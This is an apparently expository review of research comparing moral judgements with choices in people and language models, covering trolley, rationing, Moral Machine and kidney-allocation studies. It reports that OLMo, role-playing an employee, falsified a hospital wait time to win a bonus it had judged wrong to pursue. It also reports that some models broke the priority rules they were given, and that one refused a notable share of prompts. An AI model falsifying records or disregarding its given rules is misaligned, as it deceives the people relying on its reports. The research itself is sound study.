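In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 24 dilemmas and asked after each one whether an act was acceptable and whether the student would do it. Fifteen of the dilemmas were moral and offered a chance to help more people at the expense of very few. On average, students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would make it 51% of the time, so they more often said they would do something they had judged unacceptable than the reverse. In the non-moral dilemmas, such as whether to buy a new television or repair the old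 one for the same price, the two averages were the same.

A person can consistently call an act acceptable and refuse to do it, because people don't have to do everything they are permitted to do. Doing what one considers unacceptable is harder to defend. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Tassy and colleagues think that judging and choosing may rely on partly different mental processes. Alternatively, some students may have taken "acceptable" to mean acceptable to society, and been willing to defend what they said they would do.

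When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, students judged the sacrifice acceptable in 38% of answers and said they would make it in only 30%. For a stranger, the figures were 50% and 58%. (The captions of the paper's two tables appear to be swapped, but the descriptions of the versions make clear which figures are which.) The odds of students saying they would make the sacrifice were thus about three times as high for a stranger as for a close relative, while the odds of their calling it acceptable were only about 1.6 times as high. We would expect this if closeness gives people an extra reason to protect someone without making the harm seem much worse to them.

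The number of people saved did not affect judgement and choice differently. The abstract says it influenced neither answer, but according to the results section, larger numbers made students more willing to accept the sacrifice and to make it, by the same amount. So a study's conclusion about whether judgement and choice follow the same rules could depend on whether it varied only the number of people saved or only the victim's relation to the student.

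### Imagined and real choices

The students in France only imagined what they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared imagined choices with choices that appeared real. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students in Belgium came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The researchers told them that the five mice would receive a very painful but not lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students answered a written version of the same dilemma.

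Students were twice as likely not to press the button when they only imagined the situation. Their answers to standard dilemmas a week or two earlier didn't predict whether they pressed the real button. Bostyn suggests that people are free to give the most socially acceptable answer to a hypothetical question because they don't have to live with the result.

The study drew several commentaries. Plunkett and Greene (2019) disputed its conclusions in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, and Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already made such a comparison. A painful shock to a mouse is very different from a human death, so the factor of two may not hold in the dilemmas that researchers usually ask about. But the result does limit what researchers can conclude from an imagined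 choice, which measures what people say they would prioritise. People may do something else when they believe the harm is real.

### Rationing health care

Health economists need to know both how bad an illness is and whom to treat first. They often measure how bad it is with a utility, a number on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. If someone gives a condition a utility of 0.9, curing one person gains 0.1 and saving a life gains 1, so curing ten people should be worth as much as saving one life.

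*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (Ubel and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people accept such conclusions. Economics students valued three states of health by either marking a point on a scale, saying how great a risk they would take for a cure, or saying how much of their remaining life they would give up for one. In a second survey, they chose which of two groups of patients to treat. The researchers set the group sizes using the values each student had given, so that the student should have been indifferent between the groups.

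When they made choices, the students valued treating severely ill people between ten and 100,000 times as much as their utilities predicted. For the condition with a utility of 0.9, saving one life would be worth as much as curing between 100 and a million people, rather than the ten that the utilities predicted.

In the choice formula, this would look like a very large category weight for saving lives and treating the sickest. The same gap appeared when the students valued a condition by the risk or the lost years they would accept, so it can't be explained only by their squeezing scores together on the rating scale, as GPT-4o-mini did with bad acts. A more likely reason is that the utilities concern one person's health, while rationing also raises the question of what people owe to those who are worst off. Someone can think a condition is mild to live with and still refuse to let one person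 die so that many others can be cured of it.

But the students' choices were no more reliable than their ratings as a measure of their values. A treatment that seemed ten times as beneficial as another in one scenario seemed a hundred times as beneficial in others, so there was no single trade-off rate. The researchers concluded that neither set of answers translates easily into policy, and suggested that their results partly explain why the state of Oregon's list of treatments ranked by cost-effectiveness failed.

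### The case for coherent trade-offs

Guzmán and colleagues take a more favourable view of human judgement. They believe people evolved a mental system for balancing conflicting moral values, and that its judgements meet the economists' standard of rational choice. They think most dilemmas can't reveal such a system because the only options are to satisfy one value completely and neglect the other.

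In their war dilemma, a country that is certain to win can fight on with conventional weapons or bomb the other side's civilians to make it surrender sooner. In one scenario, six million soldiers die if the country doesn't bomb at all, and four million civilians die if it bombs as much as possible. Participants could also choose an amount in between, with about six fewer soldiers dying for every four civilians killed, and many did. The other scenarios varied how many civilians died for each soldier saved, and participants' judgements changed with that number. The judgements were also largely free of the contradictions that Seror looked for in models' choices.

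This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people absolutely prohibit harming civilians, no matter how many soldiers are on the other side. It fits better with the view of Landy and colleagues that people construct at least some moral judgements in the moment. Guzmán and colleagues similarly suggest that people order the possible solutions when they meet a dilemma and discard the ordering afterwards. Such an ordering could be perfectly coherent across 21 scenarios that all ask for the same kind of answer, and still differ from the one that the same person would construct for a different kind of question.

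The war dilemma used only one way of asking, so it couldn't detect a failure of procedure invariance. Its format may also encourage consistent answers, because it lists several solutions together and describes each by two numbers. This format resembles the side-by-side comparisons and matching tasks in which people pay most attention to quantities. We don't know whether participants would be as consistent if they rated one bombing plan a day, without seeing the others.

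### What a fair human benchmark must hold constant

A study that compares models with people usually needs two human measurements, one of severity and one of priority. If researchers take them from different sources, a difference in how people were asked can look like a category weight. In the case of the killings, people who saw only one version rated the direct killing 1.19 points lower than the indirect one, yet 60% of forced choices favoured the direct killing. With β set at 1, reconciling these figures in the choice formula takes a weight of about 1.6 in favour of the direct killing. With ratings from people who saw both versions, a weight of 0.3 is enough. Most of the apparent priority therefore comes from combining separate ratings with joint choices.

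Published ratings of the moral foundations vignettes have this problem, because Clifford's raters scored one sentence at a time. A researcher who wants to explain choices between two vignettes should collect new ratings with both in view, or at least check whether their order stays the same. The set of options also has to stay the same. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports attraction effects in ethical decisions: adding a third option that is similar to one of the original two, but worse, can make people favour the one it resembles.

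The wording must put human and model respondents in the same position. "Which is worse?", "Which is it acceptable to allow?" and "Which would you stop?" are different questions, and Tassy and colleagues found that the gap between what people accept and what they would do can change direction when the victim is a close relative. If the human participants imagine that they are present and can act, the model's prompt should describe the same situation. Imagined human choices are a fair comparison for a model that also answers a hypothetical question, but not for one that responds as if its action will take effect.

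Finally, the same people should give both the ratings and the choices, and some of them should do each task twice. Researchers need the repeated answers to tell a real difference between severity and priority from ordinary inconsistency. The repeated answers would also show how closely any respondent, human or model, could be expected to match the benchmark. The match might be poor for the cancer programmes, where students contradicted themselves on almost half of the pairs.

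## When a model's judgements and its choices disagree

People contradict themselves so often that a difference between a model and a human sample is hard to interpret. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking the same model for a judgement and a choice, and checking whether the choice follows from the judgement.

The comparison can reveal a gap between severity and priority, as when a model rates the professor's act as more wrong but chooses to stop the boy. It can also reveal a gap between an abstract value and a concrete case. A model might rate honesty as more important than kindness, and then advise someone to lie to a dying relative. Its judgements and choices may still agree, because it may also judge that this particular lie is right. Most studies that report inconsistent models have measured the gap between abstract values and concrete cases.

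### Reporting a stranger or a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on whistleblowing with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each prompt, someone witnessed an assault, a burglary or a fraud at one of four levels of severity. The assaults ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke the victim's bones, and the frauds from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a travel budget by $20,000. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" There were 1,296 prompts in total, 27 for each combination of severity, closeness and question. The models answered yes or no and gave a reason.

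In all six models and for all three questions, "yes" became more common as the crime got worse and less common as the relationship to the offender got closer. On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting was right, and about as often when asked whether they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and these predictions depended much more on closeness. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary but that people don't do it, out of loyalty. The researchers concluded that models can predict how personal relationships influence people but largely ignore those relationships in their own decisions.

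However, a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose each step in closeness lowers the total inside the logistic function by 1, both for the models' decisions and for their predictions about people. The only difference is that decisions start from a higher total.

| Invented example | Stranger | Acquaintance | Friend | Relative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a total of 4 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 89% |
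| Starting from a total of 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% | 50% |

The averages resemble those in the study. Reporting falls by 25 points in the first row and by 64 in the second, even though closeness has the same weight in both. Closeness may therefore have had little visible effect on the models' decisions because they almost always answered yes.

This is still the nearest existing test of severity's pull on a model's choices, because it varies severity while the type of crime, the relationship and the question stay the same. If *s* is the level of severity and *c* the degree of closeness, a version of the choice formula for this experiment is

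P(report) = σ(*a* + β*s* − δ*c*)

Here β is again how strongly severity increases the tendency to report, δ is how strongly closeness reduces it, and *a* is the general willingness to report. If β is 1.5 and δ is 0.5, one step in severity offsets three steps in closeness, so a model would be as likely to report a relative who punched someone as a stranger who shoved someone. Estimating β and δ separately for each question would show whether a model gives severity the same weight when it judges as when it decides, and would separate the effect of closeness from the ceiling.

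The study doesn't show whether priority follows severity, though. The researchers set the severity levels themselves and didn't ask the models to rate them, so a model might rate a shove and a punch as almost equally bad. Each case involves only one crime, already under way or over, so the model doesn't choose which of two harms to prevent. The models' judgements of whether reporting is right are also about what to do, not how bad the crime is. Those judgements differed little from the models' own stated decisions, while the large gap was between those decisions and what the models expected of people.

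Even these results have two weaknesses. First, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave usable answers to over 99% of the prompts about rightness and people's behaviour, but to only 82% of those about its own decision. The paper attributes unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but these should affect all three questions about equally. If 95% of DeepSeek's usable answers were yes, its true rate of reporting could be from 78% to 96%. Second, the researchers checked the predictions of human behaviour against the answers of four annotators, who judged whether each of 80 crimes *should* be reported, and those judgements can't confirm how often people actually report crimes.

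### General values and particular cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the gap between abstract values and concrete cases. It compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's ratings on a questionnaire about general moral principles with their wrongness ratings for 68 of the moral foundations vignettes. The questionnaire scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in people's wrongness ratings, depending on the kind of violation, but about 10% at most in the models' ratings. Nunes and colleagues called the models hypocrites.

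This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. People's answers vary partly because people have different values, which affect both their principles and their ratings. The variation in a model's answers came from running the same model up to 200 times. If the model has only one set of values, the differences between runs are mostly noise. Noise in the questionnaire can't predict noise in the vignettes, so even a perfectly coherent model could fail this test.

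Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared the abstract values of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with their concrete decisions. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to us) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). To measure abstract values, they gave each model a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits, such as someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities. To measure concrete decisions, they asked each model questions based on 36 conflicts. In one, a country plans a huge water project that will give it power over its region but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o wrote the 1,440 questions and scored from 1 to 6 how far each answer complied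 with a given value.

Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's average score, so their results show which values rose or fell relative to the others. In the concrete conflicts, tradition rose by 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 points and power by 0.38, and each fell in nine models. Universalism fell by 0.53 points and in eight models. The team describes this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

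Some of the change may come from the choice of conflicts. The questionnaire didn't set values against each other, while the conflicts set each value only against its opposites in Schwartz's theory. Universalism was always paired with power or achievement, never with benevolence, so the rise of benevolence and fall of universalism don't show that a model would help a friend before a stranger.

The concrete profile also changed with the situation. In another version of the conflicts, the prompt warned that delay would lead to systemic failure and required an immediate choice without compromise. The score for tradition then fell by 0.54 points and the score for conformity rose by 0.33, partly reversing the earlier shift. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, although the warning is itself a reason to think about security. Roles had a stronger effect. When Zhang and colleagues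 asked models to argue as a person on one side of a conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist, the scores moved in the expected direction for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value.

The difference between the questionnaire and the conflicts is a gap between abstract values and concrete cases. Nobody asked the models how wrong it would be to build the water project, so their decisions may have matched their judgements of severity exactly. Given the effect of roles, even in a study that did compare judgements with decisions, a model's answers could differ just because one prompt addressed it as an observer and the other as an official with a job to do.

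### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and a set of concrete choices for each question. Their main measure, the deviation, is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows that principle in the concrete choices. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the concrete choices, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini, but in moral dilemmas it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini.

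A choice that Gu and colleagues count as a deviation from a model's stated principle need not contradict that principle. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation. But the general question was about saving five lives for each life lost, and swerving into two people saves only 2.5 for each life lost. Anyone who requires at least three lives saved for each life lost would give all three answers.

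The model's explanation is harder to defend. Its reason was that swerving would harm people who were not otherwise at risk, which is just as true when the car hits one person. Other items don't test the stated principle. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid by contribution. Gu and colleagues then asked why a colleague who contributes slightly less than others insists on equal bonuses, and the model's answer was that he wants more money. When the prompt put the model in the colleague's place, its answer was that performance is hard to measure. The change looks self-serving, but both answers are about motives and neither shows how the model would divide the bonuses.

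Gu and colleagues report a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. One Gemini item has a deviation of 0.312 but a divergence of 0.000, which is impossible if both figures come from the same probabilities. The simple deviations are therefore probably safer to use.

According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the choices in Gu's study don't count as revealed preferences because the models faced no consequences. In the paper's own experiments, 20 models chose between tasks and then did the ones they chose. This works for tasks such as answering a question, but a researcher can't carry out a model's choice of which person to save. A study of moral priority therefore has to rely on hypothetical choices or on simulations that the model takes to be real.

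Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that such answers can largely determine the size of the gap between a model's judgements and its choices. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and ranked the values from the answers. They then ranked the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

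When models had to choose a side every time, the correlation between their abstract judgements and their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. It rose when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers, going from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Changing the answer options was enough to shrink or widen the gap between judgements and choices.

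A forced answer may be little more than a guess, which is a reason to drop neutral answers instead, but dropping them can leave few answers to build a ranking from. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons, so even the model with the fewest picked a winner in only about 62 of the 120 possible pairs. Mahajan and colleagues also tried adding each model's own ranking of values to its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models moved further away from theirs. Like the questionnaire study, both this experiment and Gu's measure a gap between abstract values and concrete cases.

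### When following the rules means doing harm

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) also gave models a list of priorities to follow, but chose the list themselves. They gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas about runaway trolleys, medical care, scarce resources and similar conflicts. Each model answered with and without a ranked list of rules. The Utility list ranked minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The Dual-Process list put a rule against direct physical harm to humans above a rule to minimise the number of humans harmed, then repeated the pair for animals and robots. Two further lists added a rule about harm to the agent itself.

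The scoring gives higher rules near-lexical priority. Each rule gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is an average weighted so that one step on a rule outweighs any change in the rules below it. If scores change in steps of 0.1, three rules have weights of 220, 20 and 1. One step on the first rule then adds 22 points before averaging, while raising both of the others from 0 to 1 adds 21.

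Without a list, nine of the ten models scored highest on Dual-Process, so they acted most like an agent that puts avoiding direct personal harm first. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on Utility. But Singh and colleagues write that scores on different lists are not comparable, because the lists contain different rules and some rules are easier to satisfy. For example, a model that never intervened would never break a rule against direct harm, whatever its priorities. We can't infer a model's priorities from its best score without knowing how an agent that chose at random, or always did nothing, would score on each list.

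The models' response to instructions is stronger evidence. Singh and colleagues compared four dilemmas under the Utility list, each of which required the model to sacrifice one person to save five. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a trolley in more than 90% of runs. When they had to push someone in front of it, nine of the ten moved towards doing nothing in more than half of the runs. The models complied far less often when the sacrifice meant throwing a passenger out of a lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs. The numbers of lives and the instructions were the same in all four dilemmas, so neither can explain the change.

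These experiments measure priority but not severity. Singh and colleagues didn't ask the models whether pushing a man is worse than letting five people die. A model that judges pushing to be worse and refuses to push is acting on its own judgement, even though it disobeys the list. The disagreement in this study is between the model's choice and a priority that someone else imposed. The model is also choosing between causing a harm and allowing one, which differs from choosing which of two other people's acts to stop.

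Even when the models were given the list, their most common choice violated the ranking in 14% to 27% of the combinations of dilemma and list. Singh and colleagues call these cases uncorrectable. In 47% to 60% of combinations, the list corrected a wrong choice. But it raised the models' average scores by only 0.013 to 0.050, so most of these corrections probably involved rules with little weight.

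### Is safety training the cause?

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it to be a useful and safe assistant, a stage called post-training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches the model to give answers that people prefer. Singh and colleagues suggest that the safety part of post-training teaches models to avoid output that looks harmful, such as "harvest the organs", even when their instructions require it. This would explain why models comply with the order to pull a lever but not with the order to kill a patient.

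Several other explanations fit at least some of the results. People tend to make the same distinction between the lever and the push, and models' training texts discuss these cases often. A base model might therefore show the same pattern before any safety training, but Singh and colleagues tested no base models. They cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning models for use as chatbots can bias them towards inaction, but a general preference for doing nothing can't be the whole explanation, since all ten models pulled the lever. The lever case is so well known that the models may have learned the usual answer, a risk that Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

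Some models may also have trouble applying the rules. Command-R 7B was told to put humans before robots when a fire threatened one maintenance worker and four robots. It chose to push the worker off a ledge and said the robots could help with future rescues. Training to avoid harmful output can't explain that choice, which was both harmful and against the rules. But poor reasoning doesn't explain why the same models pulled a lever to save five people but wouldn't push someone to save them, so the uncorrectable cases probably have more than one cause.

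Outright refusals explain little of the disagreement between models' judgements and their choices. Singh and colleagues treated a refusal as a decision to do nothing, which matters for GPT-OSS-20B because it refused 19% of all prompts and 29% of the medical ones. The other nine models refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts.

A better test of the effect of training is to start with one base model and compare different kinds of post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait was 38 minutes. A wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. The model either said which option Dana should choose, or answered as Dana and chose one. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, said she should report 38 minutes. When it answered as Dana,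 it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Such contradictions occurred in 19% of a set of scenarios. These scenarios were selected because the model's actions in them were mixed or went against its judgement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often contradictions occur in general. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the incentive with harmless filler, the rate was 10%. Comparing the same scenarios with and without the incentive gave a difference of 10 points (interval 0 to 19). A more precise measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option, gave a difference of 5.4 points (interval 2.1 to 8.6). The incentive therefore seems to make the model act against its judgement slightly more often.

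Post-training affects whether a model acts on its own judgement. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap between its judgements and its choices, but Tulu 3, which Ai2 post-trained from the same base model, had no detectable gap. However, the two kinds of post-training differ in many ways besides safety. The direction of the gap also differs from CORDA. OLMo and Llama did things they had judged wrong, whereas the models in CORDA avoided a harmful act that their instructions required.

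Reblitz-Richardson also compared different types of scenario. If safety training makes models especially reluctant to *do* harm, they should contradict themselves least when the wrong option would hurt someone who isn't present. OLMo contradicted itself in 22% of those scenarios, compared with 14% to 22% of the scenarios about honesty, forbidden shortcuts and favouritism. This result doesn't support the safety-training explanation, but there were only 18 scenarios about harm to others, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

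The whistleblowing study compared four versions of OLMo, two with 7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion, trained either to follow instructions or to reason at length. Two versions answered that they would report a crime about as often as they judged reporting right (60% and 58% of prompts in one, 99% for both in the other). The other two judged reporting right in 77% and 84% of prompts but answered that they would report in only 61% and 53%. So some models' decisions don't closely match their judgements. Because all four versions had been through post-training, the comparison doesn't show what safety training added.

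Part of the gap between judgement and action may come from how much a model reasons before it answers. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, the model explained its judgement before giving it but chose its action immediately. When OLMo and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgements. In CORDA, the requested reply lists the action before the justification, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to choose before writing any reasons.

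Reasoning before answering might make models follow CORDA's lists more closely, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more humane. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule harms an absent third party, and reasoning still moved OLMo and GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying it. To test whether safety training causes a gap between judgements and choices, a researcher would have to post-train one base model with and without the safety examples, then ask both versions which harm is worse and which they would prevent.

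## Do models and people choose differently when harms conflict?

Few studies have asked the same model both how bad two harms are and which it would prevent. More often, studies give people and models the same conflict and compare their choices. Models usually agree with people when one option is clearly better, and often disagree when the considerations compete. Some of this disagreement probably reflects different priorities, but some comes from the labels on the options, a reluctance to act, or comparing one model with a crowd of people.

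### How conjoint analysis works

Conjoint analysis estimates how much each feature of an option affects people's choices. Researchers describe every option by the same list of features, vary those features at random and collect many choices. They then compare how often respondents choose options with and without a given feature. Because the other features vary at random, they should be about equally common in both groups and can't explain the difference.

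The Moral Machine, a large online experiment published in 2018, used this method to find out whom people think a self-driving car should spare. In each scenario, the car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. In one, it can drive through two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The scenarios differ in nine features: species (humans or pets), number of victims, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians obey the signal, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve.

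The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect. If respondents spare the humans in 80% of scenarios that set humans against pets, and the pets in the other 20%, the effect of species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An effect of 1 means they always spare the humans, 0 means species makes no difference, and −1 means they always spare the pets.

### The Moral Machine with 52 models

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models from 2023 and 2024 on between 5,000 and 50,000 such scenarios each, and compared their preferences with those of the original human participants. Many models shared people's strongest preferences, which were for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. On other features, they exaggerated or reversed people's preferences.

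| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The figures are approximate, and those for Claude 3 Opus describe a group of three Claude models with similar results. That group's choices also favoured sparing people of lower social status (−0.3), while human participants' choices favoured those of higher status (0.3). GPT-4o's choices depended less on age than people's did (0.2 against 0.5) and more on whether pedestrians were obeying the law (0.8 against 0.4).

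Bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the distance between each model's nine effects and people's. The closest model was a GPT-4 version from January 2024, at 0.6, while two small Gemma 2 models were at 2.0. Larger open models tended to be closer (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. The distance doesn't show whether a model exaggerates a human preference or reverses it. For example, people's effect for pedestrians over passengers is 0.1, so a model with an effect of 0.6 and a model with an effect of −0.4 would be equally far from people.

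### What a stronger preference could mean

The study collected no severity ratings, so it can't show why GPT-4 spares humans over pets more often than people do. An effect of 0.6 means sparing the humans 80% of the time, which takes a total of about 1.4 inside the logistic function of the choice formula. An effect of 0.9 means sparing them 95% of the time, which takes about 2.9. Suppose that people rate a human death as one point worse than a pet's and that their β is 1.4. A model could reach 2.9 in at least three ways:

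- It rates the human death as 2.1 points worse and has the same β as people.
- It gives the same ratings as people but follows them more consistently, with a β of 2.9.
- It has the same ratings and the same β, and adds a category weight of 1.5 for humans.

Only the first is a difference in severity, and only the third is a category weight. All three produce the same choices.

The human figure is also an average over many people, so an effect of 0.6 could mean that everyone spares the humans 80% of the time, or that 80% of people always do and 20% never do. In the second case, a model that always spares the humans agrees with 80% of people, even though its effect of 1 looks extreme next to the human average. The averages therefore don't establish bin Ahmad and Takemoto's interpretation of the strong effects as an excessive emphasis on certain principles.

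### Changing "Case 1" to "(A)"

In these scenarios, a model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested how much the results depend on those labels. They first reproduced Takemoto's earlier results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model almost exactly. When they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, and it now chose "(B)" in almost all of its valid answers.

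Each kind of victim should appear equally often under both labels, so that a model that always picks the same label shows no preference. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program did not balance the labels this way. On features such as species and age, choosing Case 1 favoured one side about three times as often as the other, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to have a preference of about 0.5 on each. For passengers and pedestrians, choosing Case 1 always favoured the same side, so the same model would appear to have an absolute preference.

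This affects the study of 52 models, which reused the earlier results for four models and generated its other scenarios by the earlier method. If the imbalance carried over, some of the study's stranger findings may be artefacts. For example, one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7) and the next strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7). An update that changed which label the model tends to pick could cause this reversal without changing the model's priorities.

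Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo chose Case 2 in at least 95% of scenarios, and many features had almost no effect on their choices. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still had consistent preferences on several features, though these often differed from what Takemoto had reported.

Larger models also gave more consistent answers when the wording changed. With the new labels, the large Llama changed its answer in 20% of scenarios and the small Llama 2 in 53%. Changing only the separator between the instructions and the scenarios changed 11% of the large model's answers. The answers were sampled randomly, so some would probably have changed even with an identical prompt. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. That seems right for the small models and for weak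 effects such as fitness, but some of the larger models' preferences remained in the balanced scenarios.

### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, cases in which two patients need the only available kidney and the one who doesn't get it is likely to die within a year. These cases closely fit the definition of a prevention choice. The team compared the models' choices with people's choices in three earlier studies.

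In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependents. In nine of the 14 pairs, they differed in only one of these respects. Models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the one with fewer. This preference was unstable, because Claude chose a different patient in 36% of the pairs when the prompt listed Patient B first.

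The second experiment tested how people and models combine several considerations. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy apart from the kidney disease or in remission from skin cancer. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. The 289 human participants and the models agreed on the top two kinds (young light drinkers) and the bottom two (old heavy drinkers), but disagreed about the four in between.

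| Rank | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | young, heavy drinker, healthy | young, heavy drinker, healthy | old, light drinker, healthy |
| 4 | old, light drinker, healthy | young, heavy drinker, cancer | old, light drinker, cancer |
| 5 | young, heavy drinker, cancer | old, light drinker, healthy | young, heavy drinker, healthy |
| 6 | old, light drinker, cancer | old, light drinker, cancer | young, heavy drinker, cancer |

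People generally treated age as more important than drinking, but they preferred a healthy old light drinker to a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. DeepSeek-R1 ranked every young patient above every old one, and Llama ranked every light drinker above every heavy one. Dickerson and colleagues compare these rankings to lexical priority and think models may differ from people more in how flexibly they combine factors than in which factors they favour.

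However, a large weight on one trait would explain the same orders. If a patient gets 4 points for being young, 3 for drinking little and 2 for being healthy, the totals reproduce people's order. Raising the points for youth to 6 reproduces DeepSeek's. The models also made exceptions. The published results imply that DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient in about 96% of the pairs that differed in age, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose order was also apparently strict, chose the lighter drinker in about 93% of the pairs that differed in drinking. The experiment used only two ages and two levels of drinking, so it couldn't vary the differences between patients enough to tell a strict rule from a strong preference.

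Some of the models' priorities also depended on earlier questions in the conversation. The models normally saw their previous questions and answers, as the human participants had. When the researchers asked about each pair of patients in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first, so their answers are poor evidence of a stable priority. Swapping the positions of the two patients made no clear difference in this experiment, so position doesn't explain the models' priorities.

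### Contested cases and coin tosses

In the third experiment, Dickerson and colleagues compared easy cases with contested ones, using scenarios that 150 people had answered. In the easy cases, one patient was better on every feature. Typically, over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In the contested cases, each patient had some advantages, and in several, most models chose the patient most people had rejected.

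In these disagreements, having child dependents or drinking lightly could make up for a patient's record of serious crimes in people's choices, but often not in models' choices. Models also gave more weight than people to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less weight to time on the waiting list and obesity. This is some of the best evidence that models and people have different priorities, since random errors wouldn't lead most models to choose the same patient. However, if people split 55% to 45%, a model that disagrees with the majority still agrees with almost half of them.

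Models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs of the first experiment, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while each model went against its own usual choice in between 0.2% and 6% of its answers. As in the Moral Machine, this compares one model with many people, each of whom might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison still matters because a hospital or company might use one model for all its decisions, and patients would face a single view where a group of people would have disagreed.

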